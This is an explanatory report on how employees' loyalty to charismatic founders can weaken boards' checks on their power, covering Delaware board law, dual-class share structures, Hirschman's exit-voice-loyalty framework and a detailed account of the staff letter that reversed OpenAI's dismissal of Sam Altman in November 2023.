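# Employee loyalty to charismatic founders and its effect on checks against their power

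## How founders can be removed and what employees can do about it

At most large companies, a board of directors has the legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Employees don't have that power, but they can stop working. People who worry about a company leader gathering too much power therefore often count the staff as a second safeguard.

That safeguard is less certain when staff admire the leader. Staff follow a charismatic founder because of personal qualities they see in that person, beyond the powers of the office. They may side with the founder against the directors who are supposed to oversee the founder. If they do, the founder becomes more entrenched, meaning harder to remove regardless of conduct or performance.

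### What a board can do

*Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a chapter in a law text, describes the usual corporate structure as a triangle with the shareholders at its base. Shareholders choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive and other officers, set policy and oversee the officers' work. The details vary by jurisdiction, and Delaware law matters most for American companies because so many incorporate there.

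Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board set officers' terms, so the board can ordinarily vote to dismiss a chief executive. By default, more than half the directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a nine-seat board, three directors can therefore dismiss the chief executive if only five attend. The board can also act without meeting, but only if every director consents in writing, so a chief executive with a board seat can block a dismissal by that method. Shareholders cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but holders of a majority of the votes can remove directors, with or without cause.

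Employees' only role in this chain is to provide information. The same statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. In practice, a board learns about the company largely from people the chief executive manages.

Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in its interest. The State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty in this sense means putting the company's interest ahead of their own, not standing by a chief executive. Care means informing themselves properly before deciding. Courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet both standards, so judges seldom second-guess a board's decision to fire or keep a founder.

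*Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) explains the limit on a board's deference to a founder through the *Caremark* doctrine, which dates from a 1996 Delaware case. Directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of the business, or if they consciously ignore warning signs. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead over Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The company's directors had set up no way to keep track of food safety. In 2021 a Delaware court let claims proceed against Boeing's directors, who had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two crashes of the 737 MAX, and that case settled for $237.5 million. A board that simply trusts a gifted founder therefore takes a legal risk. But both suits came after people had died. The doctrine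 gives directors a reason to ask questions early, but it does little by itself to make them act early.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must instead serve the purpose in its charter. If dismissing a popular chief executive would halve the value of a business, a board elected by shareholders would have a strong reason to keep the executive. A nonprofit board that controls a business would have to ask whether the dismissal serves the nonprofit's purpose, even if outside investors lose money. Nonprofit directors are also often harder to replace. Delaware's ordinary board rules apply to nonprofits with members in the role of stockholders, but many nonprofits have no members apart from the directors, who choose their own successors. Nobody else can vote those directors out, so anyone who wants a different decision has to persuade or pressure them. OpenAI had a board of this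 kind in 2023.

Some AI companies fall between the two types. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes it easier for directors to defend almost any decision for or against a founder.

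### How founders make removal difficult

The most common way for founders to keep control is a second class of shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined with a little over 9% of the shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies going public in 2025, 15 of 31 had more than one class.

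Even when a founder holds extra votes, the board typically keeps the formal authority to remove him or her as chief executive, Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters. But the directors know before they do so that the founder can vote them out afterwards, and that the new directors can reverse the decision.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went further in the terms it proposed for its public offering in June 2026. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, protested the terms in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk's Class B shares would carry ten votes each, and his share of the total vote would rise from 85.1% to 88.4%. Class B holders would separately elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share existed. Musk would be chairman, chief executive and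 chief technical officer, and only the Class B holders, whom he controls, could remove him from those posts. The arrangement would have no end date, whereas the Council asks for equal votes within seven years.

Control over who sits on the board matters as much as control of the votes. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder, and SpaceX intended to use the exemption. A founder in that position can fill the board with friends, former colleagues and people who owe their seats to the founder's goodwill. Staggered terms also protect whoever already controls the board. Delaware companies may divide their directors into up to three groups, with one group up for election each year, and shareholders can then, by default, remove a director only for cause. If the founder's allies control the board, outside shareholders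 need two annual elections to win a majority.

Founders can also raise money without giving up votes. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a new kind of Meta share that Mark Zuckerberg can use to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash while keeping his controlling stake intact.

Under Anthropic's proposed structure, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake would elect most of the board. The seven co-founders would together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the remaining directors. If most of the co-founders could not agree, Lichtenberg notes, that share's votes would be split in the same proportions as the public's. Although the public could not remove anyone under this plan, no single founder could pick the whole board.

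There is a respectable case for founder control. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Some of that gap may be selection, since the companies investors want most are the ones that can get them to accept more than one share class. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, grant for the sake of argument that Musk is the best person to run SpaceX but still object to how secure his control is. They argue that someone who knows how to increase a company's value may take an unfair share of it, and that a leader who is outstanding at 54 may be a poor one at 74. Musk could also sell most of his stake and keep control, though he would then have much less reason to care about the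 share price. And the terms that keep him in office do not require him to spend any particular amount of time at SpaceX.

Legal devices are only part of what entrenches founders, though. Jackson (2026), in *What is the solution to corporate imperialism?*, doubts that they are even the main part, because shareholders often endorse the founder when they get a vote. Tesla's shareholders, for example, ratified Musk's pay package and approved the company's move to Texas. If she is right, much of a founder's security depends on what other people believe about the founder, and employees may share those beliefs.

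### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for what unhappy employees can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how members and customers respond when an organisation declines. Exit means leaving because of a problem, and voice means raising it with people who could act on it.

Speaking up (voice) sends a clearer message than leaving (exit). In Lowenstein's (2025) example, a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked has made the problem clear, but if the diner just never returns, the owner has to guess why. Exit is forceful, but it rules out using voice later, while someone who has spoken up can still leave.

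In Hirschman's account, loyalty affects both exit and voice. It "holds exit at bay", as Lowenstein quotes him, by making people reluctant to leave even when leaving would be easy. That delay can strengthen voice. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and if attachment keeps them in place, they have a reason to argue for fixing problems. Their arguments carry weight partly because they might still leave, and a threat to leave is more persuasive when it comes from someone who would clearly rather stay. Adelman's *Listen Closely* gives the example of James Mattis, who served two years as Donald Trump's defense secretary despite profound disagreements with the president, and then resigned.

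Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treated voice as a burden, because it takes time and effort, and exit as generally free of burden unless loyalty was present. In a follow-up essay with the same title, Hirschman argued that the effort of voice can become a benefit, because people sometimes value taking part. This helps explain collective protest, since a person may join for the sake of joining.

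So loyalty can make employees better critics when, like Hirschman's loyal member, they are attached to the organisation and want it to recover. But if they are attached to the leader, and the leader is the problem, loyalty does not push them to complain. Hirschman also saw that managers have a short-run interest in avoiding complaints and departures, and that the methods they use to build loyalty often suppress both.

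### Employees as a safeguard

Employees can arguably restrain a leader because the leader depends on them. A chief executive cannot write the software, keep the accounts and run the data centres alone, so even a bad plan needs other people to carry it out. Those people may notice misconduct months before any director hears of it, as when an accountant sees an odd transfer or an engineer sees a skipped test. They can then refuse the task, tell the board or a regulator, or resign. One resignation does a company little harm, but losing a whole team at once may outweigh anything the plan could gain, and a leader who expects this may never try it.

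Employees' refusal to work is an appealing check largely because no share structure can remove it. A founder with 88% of the votes still cannot make anyone come to work, and staff have sometimes restrained chief executives by refusing to. But the check fails if the founder can run the company with very few employees. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises the same problem for governments, because as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders.

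It also fails if the staff are unwilling, and loyalty could make them so in two ways. The everyday one is silence, which means knowingly withholding a concern that one could raise. An employee may see that something is wrong and say nothing, to spare the founder embarrassment or to avoid looking disloyal. Others may never become concerned, because they assume that someone so capable has already thought of the problem. This isn't silence in the strict sense, but it has the same effect on the board. The directors receive reassuring reports, and the law protects them for relying on those reports in good faith.

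Employee loyalty can also weaken oversight in a way that appears only in a crisis. The board acts against the founder, and the staff respond with a workforce campaign, which is collective action to reinstate or protect a leader by petition, stoppage or threat to resign. The argument that employees act as a safeguard relies on the same bargaining power, but here the staff use it against the board. Directors may still think their decision was correct but conclude that they have to reverse it, because without employees a company is worth little to its shareholders and a nonprofit can do little for its purpose. OpenAI's directors faced that choice in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned.

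Employees' silence about a founder's conduct can make a later staff campaign against the founder's removal more likely. If few people have raised concerns with the board, the directors will have little evidence when they act and little to show the staff afterwards. Still, a campaign does not prove that loyalty has defeated a sound check, because boards make mistakes and employees may know the company better than the directors do.

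### Loyal to whom, or to what

Employees who sign the same petition in support of a founder may be loyal to quite different things, although commentators tend to call any such campaign loyalty to the founder. It helps to ask what each employee would do if the founder left for a rival.

Someone who is personally loyal, meaning attached to the leader as an individual, would want to follow. Personal loyalty is the motive closest to what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional gifts. It is also the most dangerous to oversight, because evidence against the leader threatens the attachment.

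Employees who are loyal to their colleagues tend to follow the group. They may sign a letter supporting the founder because friends have signed, or because the group will break up otherwise, and have no strong view of the founder. They could as easily join a walkout against a chief executive. A related attachment is organisational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by membership of their organisation. It would incline them to stay when the founder goes, and to resent whoever seems to be endangering the organisation, whether that is the board or the founder.

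Employees who are loyal to a mission accept a mission narrative, a shared account of why the organisation's success matters to the world. They will defend the founder for as long as they think the mission needs that person. In principle, they should also be the quickest to turn on a founder who betrays the mission. Whether they do depends on who tells them what the mission requires, and that is usually the founder.

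Employees with shares or options also want to protect the share price, and will back whoever they think can do that. They might defend a founder they dislike, or drop one they admire once he or she becomes a liability. Their holdings don't necessarily give them a say in how the company is run. Meta's new shares could make a researcher rich without giving them a vote. Anthropic's plan, by contrast, includes a class of stock that has no economic value but lets employees other than the co-founders vote on certain limited matters.

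## How a staff letter reversed OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. In between, almost the whole staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. No employee or investor had the legal power to overrule the directors, so the case shows fairly clearly what a workforce campaign can do to a board. Several of the people involved have since testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

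### The board's powers and its suspicions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it added a commercial arm that could raise money from investors and pay them limited returns, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

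The directors' duty was to OpenAI's charitable purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft, the largest investor, had pledged about $13 billion. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Microsoft had approval rights over mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, but no seat on the board.

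McCauley testified that OpenAI's founders had built this structure to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She and Toner learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Altman said that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the launch was only a research preview of existing technology, but conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about it. Lopatto (2026) reported from Toner's deposition that she concluded Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

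*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists other grievances. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned it had approved only one. Directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he did not benefit from it. Toner said at the trial that no single cause had led to the dismissal. The directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

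Much of the directors' evidence came from two of Altman's senior colleagues. One was Sutskever, who spent about a year gathering it, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least that long, but had thought it unfeasible until several directors left and a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The outside directors then asked him for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing message because he feared a leak, and kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make them go away.

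The other was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of the screenshots. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which she complained directly to Altman about constant panic and shifting priorities. Murati later testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

A serious weakness of the memo, which Sutskever acknowledged under questioning, was that he had relied on Murati's account of many episodes without checking it with the other people involved. One section concerned whether Altman had misreported a colleague's view on sending GPT-4 Turbo to an internal safety board. Sutskever never asked the colleague, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the model had gone through that review. His memo suggested several people the directors might interview, but he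 didn't know whether the directors had spoken to any of them. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to them himself.

### Thursday to Sunday: the dismissal and the first threats

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The three outside directors needed Sutskever because they held only three of the board's six seats. They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare. She warned Microsoft by phone 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

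The board told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday that he was fired, and published its statement immediately. The directors wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but did not describe any incident. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign.

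OpenAI held a staff meeting at two o'clock on Friday. Employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a coup, according to *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. He said he understood why they chose that word but disagreed with it, because the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it".

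Sutskever misjudged how his colleagues would react. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". The mistake is surprising because he was a co-founder who worked with them every day. The outside directors knew the staff less well.

Altman and Brockman may have encouraged employees to see Altman's firing as a coup. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." This evidence is secondhand, and it is unclear whether any such calls came before the staff meeting, where employees were already using the word "coup" two hours after the announcement.

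The executives soon turned against the board too. Sutskever described a meeting at which they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever recalled her putting it even more directly, and said he disagreed with her at the time. The executives also recommended that the whole board resign in favour of a "qualified board", according to the staff letter quoted by the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

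Toner's reply is defensible as a view of a nonprofit director's duty, because a charity set up to make powerful AI benefit humanity need not preserve a company in all circumstances. But to executives trying to hold that company together, it sounded like indifference to their work, and it gave the staff a damaging quotation.

According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger on Saturday in which the rival lab Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and held a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors would probably also have needed Microsoft's consent, because its approval rights covered mergers.

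Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing a new subsidiary for Altman, Microsoft RAI Inc. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that the company had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. That would have matched employees' pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned.

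Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the board publicly stood by its decision. The directors wrote that his behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This explanation went further than Friday's but still did not describe an incident. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. He also wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

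### Monday: the letter

The letter became public on Monday, November 20. DailyAI reproduces it in full, as does Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and of jeopardising its work by the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, had replaced Murati within two days, and had said that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". They did not argue that Altman had been honest with the board.

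The signers wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman, after which every current director would resign. For the new directors they suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. In the next sentence they were firmer, saying they would take "this step imminently" if the board refused. The wording let employees sign without being strictly bound to resign, but the directors had to plan for the possibility that everyone would.

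Murati was the first to sign the letter, which complained about missing evidence, though she had given Sutskever most of the contents of his memo. Sutskever signed too, after apologising publicly for his part in the board's actions. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in her conversations with them.

The best final count of signatures is 747 out of 770 employees, or 97%. It comes from a Financial Times report, published as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, whose sources had direct knowledge of the total at the end of Monday. Reports vary because people kept signing. Neowin reported nearly 500 out of more than 700 employees, Fortune (2023) more than 500, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) at least 725, and Maginative's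 *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* over 737 out of 770. The often-repeated figure of 738 is probably another interim count. Field later reported "more than 750" but gave no date or headcount. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature on its copy belonged to an employee, so even 747 may be slightly off.

### Tuesday: a settlement

On Tuesday, Altman, Microsoft and the remaining directors negotiated over who would sit on a new board. Altman texted Nadella and his colleagues to ask what they thought of candidates. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a games executive. At trial, he acknowledged that he had opposed them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He also testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started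 these discussions.

By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "too risky" because he was unpredictable and would be deciding Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

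The staff did not get everything they demanded in their letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained theirs at first. Altman also had to accept an inquiry into his conduct (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). These concessions suggest that the directors still had some bargaining power on Tuesday, even with 97% of the staff against them.

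### How much the letter did

Murati herself doubted that the letter would work. In an overnight exchange before it became public, Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board. She answered that it "wouldn't matter" and that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". At the end of Monday, with 747 names on the letter, the directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would really leave, according to The Irish Times. They settled about a day later. The threat very likely played some part, but other people were also putting pressure on them.

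Sutskever's switch seems to have mattered to the people running the campaign. Early on Monday Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time, and she replied, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition." But his switch could not reverse the decision by itself, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of the board, which had shrunk to four. They did lose the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who was also the person best placed to explain the dismissal to its researchers.

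The letter may have affected the directors partly through Sutskever. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change his position. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. If that was his reason, he may not have changed his mind about Altman, only decided that keeping him out would now do the company too much harm.

The executives could damage the board's position in ways that ordinary signatories could not. The board had chosen Murati to run the company, so her refusal to support its decision left it without a successor whom the staff already trusted. Toner said that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind". Murati said that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and didn't get a good enough one, but she had texted Altman that they had explained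 "all the reasons and the issues with you". If she had told the staff on Friday that some of the concerns were her own, the directors would have had a much better chance of withstanding the pressure.

Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to resign credible. A few hundred people who resign together normally have to find new jobs one by one, and they may lose their shares and the equipment they need for their research. Microsoft offered to solve most of these problems at once. Rivals were also recruiting, and Salesforce's Marc Benioff offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, but only Microsoft proposed to take in the whole company under Altman. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining a competitor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman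 feud*. His offer therefore served Microsoft whether or not Altman returned to OpenAI.

OpenAI's other investors had less leverage over the board. Thrive Capital led efforts to bring Altman back, and some venture investors were exploring a lawsuit. But the investors couldn't vote out any director, and a court would have judged the directors by whether they had served the nonprofit's purpose. The investors' pressure probably mattered most because it suggested that OpenAI would struggle to raise funds under Shear.

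The most likely explanation is that these pressures worked because they came together. Employees and executives had been threatening to resign since the weekend. The letter showed who was making the threat and how many they were, and Microsoft had offered the signatories jobs. By siding with the staff, Murati and Sutskever left the directors without insiders who could have defended them. Nobody can say how many of the 747 signatories would have left, because they never had to choose.

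### Rescue or loss of oversight

Many people in the industry concluded that the staff had saved OpenAI from an incompetent board. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* noted that within days it was already conventional wisdom that the directors had overplayed their hand. Sutskever's testimony gives this view considerable support. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The board gave its chosen successor less than a day's notice and its largest investor a few minutes', and it had no explanation it was willing to give the staff. Nadella called it "amateur city" at trial and said he never got a specific explanation. He had a large investment to protect, but Murati, who shared many of the directors' concerns, was also alarmed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her testimony that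 OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

This defence is partly circular, though. By Monday, OpenAI was in danger of collapse largely because its employees were threatening to leave, so the danger can't fully justify the threat. But some of the danger predated the letter, because Brockman, Pachocki and other researchers had resigned on Friday. An employee who wanted the company to survive could reasonably have thought on Monday that only bringing Altman back could save it.

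On the less favourable view, the staff disabled the body responsible for supervising Altman. Four directors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had concluded that they could not trust what he told them. Most employees had seen none of the evidence, but they demanded that all four resign. Altman then helped choose the directors who would investigate him. Microsoft, whose commercial pressure the nonprofit was meant to withstand, advised on the candidates. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Nadella said that safety had not been the problem and that the board needed maturity.

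Both views can be right, because one concerns how the directors carried out the dismissal and the other concerns how its reversal affected oversight. The directors' mistakes gave the staff good reason to demand an explanation, a pause or an outside inquiry, but less reason to demand Altman's return before an inquiry was held. By the time the inquiry began, the staff had already threatened to resign over his removal, and they might have done so again if it had gone against him.

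### The inquiry, the trial and the people who left

OpenAI (2023) announced in December that Taylor and Summers were overseeing the inquiry and had hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not a full report. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. They also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

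The findings support part of each view, because the directors were entitled to act as they did but handled it badly. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers judged the specific accusations of dishonesty. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

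Altman regained his board seat in 2024, as the board grew. By May 2026 it had eight members, and D'Angelo was the only one left from the board that dismissed Altman. Summers had resigned in November 2025 after his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was revealed.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026 and put much of this story on the record. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and they did not rule on the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled his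 directors, whether they had been right to dismiss him, or whether the staff had been right to bring him back.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Free Press Journal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because his deadline for suing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, Fortune reported. Even a successful appeal would concern OpenAI's duties as a charity, and a court might never have to rule on Altman's dismissal.

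Altman told the jury that his removal had felt like "an incredible betrayal". He said he had seen years of his work about to be destroyed, and that he could have had more money and a "much easier life" at Microsoft, according to California Insider. His texts from the weekend partly support his claim that he was trying to save the company. In one, he told Murati that he was still willing to walk away if it would help, but he sent it while negotiating his return and may not have been entirely serious.

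The letter's two most important signatories did not stay long. Sutskever left in May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*) and founded a lab called Safe Superintelligence. In his deposition, he said he had a big new vision that better suited a new company. He also confirmed that the memo had reflected his view of Altman when he wrote it. Murati also left and co-founded an AI company. She testified that Altman created chaos, set executives against one another and at times deceived her, but that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

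## Why staff rally to a leader dismissed without explanation

The OpenAI staff's letter mostly addressed how the directors had behaved rather than whether they were right to distrust Altman. The signatories had spent three days watching how the board handled the dismissal but had seen almost nothing of the case against him.

### From a secret vote to a staff revolt

A board that distrusts its chief executive usually prepares the dismissal in secret, because the chief executive manages the staff and could organise a defence. Almost nobody outside the boardroom expects the dismissal when it happens. The board then publishes a short statement that gives no reason, or only a very general one.

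Employees want to know what happened, and the dismissed leader can tell them at once. The leader may be the only person offering a detailed account. Employees also know the leader, whereas many have never met a director.

Staff who haven't heard the accusations against a leader can still judge whether the leader got a hearing, how much warning the company had, and whether the directors consulted anyone who works there. A sudden dismissal planned in secret does badly on all three, so many employees conclude that the decision itself was bad. Reinstatement is then an obvious demand, since it would undo a decision that nobody has defended to them.

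Some employees also take the board's silence as evidence that its case is weak, reasoning that directors with a good case would make it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because boards with good cases often keep quiet too. Suppose nine in ten boards with a weak case say nothing, as do seven in ten with a strong one. An employee who first thought a strong case and a weak one equally likely should, after hearing nothing, still put the chance of a strong case at about 44%.

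### Research on explanations and fairness

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 independent samples to study how people react when someone in authority explains an unwelcome decision, or fails to. They examined whether the decision-maker gave an explanation and whether it was adequate, and found strong effects on people's sense of fairness and their willingness to cooperate, retaliate or withdraw. People who received an adequate explanation were less inclined to retaliate, and that relationship was moderate to strong.

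The study tested a theory that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. An unexplained dismissal leaves staff free to imagine that a warning or an outside inquiry would have solved the problem. If the directors had already tried a warning without success, saying so would remove one of those alternatives.

In the same research, excuses, in which a manager denies responsibility or pleads mitigating circumstances, generally worked better than justifications, in which the manager accepts responsibility and defends the decision. The excuse had to be believable, however. This is a problem for boards, because directors who have just voted to remove someone can hardly deny responsibility. At most, they can show that something compelled the decision, such as an outside investigator's findings.

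Bobocel and Zdaniuk, who reviewed the research on workplace explanations, argue that an explanation's effect also depends on who receives it. Admirers of a founder may reject an explanation that would satisfy a neutral colleague. Employees who already trust their managers are probably readier to call an explanation adequate, so trust can be a cause of that judgment as well as a result.

A second line of research helps explain why procedure matters so much when people know little. Van den Bos and Lind (2002), in *Uncertainty management by means of fairness judgments*, propose that people need to feel certain about the world and their place in it, and that when they can't, they look for signs that those in charge are treating them fairly. In a 1997 experiment, the same two psychologists and two colleagues varied whether participants had a say in a decision about their reward, and whether they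 knew what another participant had received. Having a say affected people's satisfaction with their own reward more when they didn't know the other person's, because they relied on the procedure when they had no way to judge the result.

Van den Bos (2001), in *Uncertainty management*, then tested whether merely thinking about uncertainty has a similar effect. In three experiments, some participants first answered two questions about what being uncertain made them think and feel. The fairness of the procedure affected how these participants felt about their treatment more than it affected how the others felt about theirs.

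Employees whose chief executive has just been dismissed without explanation are uncertain about what happened and about their own jobs, so both findings should apply to them. But the experiments measured how people felt about their own treatment, not whether they would sign a petition to reinstate someone else. The research makes it likely that an unexplained dismissal will anger staff, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will act on that anger, or how many will.

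### Why boards keep their reasons to themselves

Directors have good reasons for saying little, starting with the risk of a defamation suit. Calling a chief executive dishonest attacks that person's fitness for the job, and many American states presume that a false claim of this kind causes harm. Truth is a defence, but the company may spend years in court proving it. American law gives some protection to good-faith statements made to people with a shared interest in the subject, which can include employees. But a company can lose that protection by spreading an accusation too widely, and a message to several hundred staff is likely to reach the press within minutes.

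Legal privilege makes lawyers even more cautious about explaining a dismissal. It keeps a client's confidential conversations with its lawyers out of court, but a company that publishes its lawyers' conclusions may have to hand over related documents as well. The underlying facts are not privileged, so a board could describe a misleading report from the chief executive without disclosing legal advice about it. But lawyers preparing for a possible lawsuit often prefer that the board say nothing.

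Directors may also withhold their reasons to protect the people who gave them information. At OpenAI, many of the episodes in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and a detailed public account might have identified her. People who complain about a chief executive usually work for that person, and will continue to if the dismissal fails.

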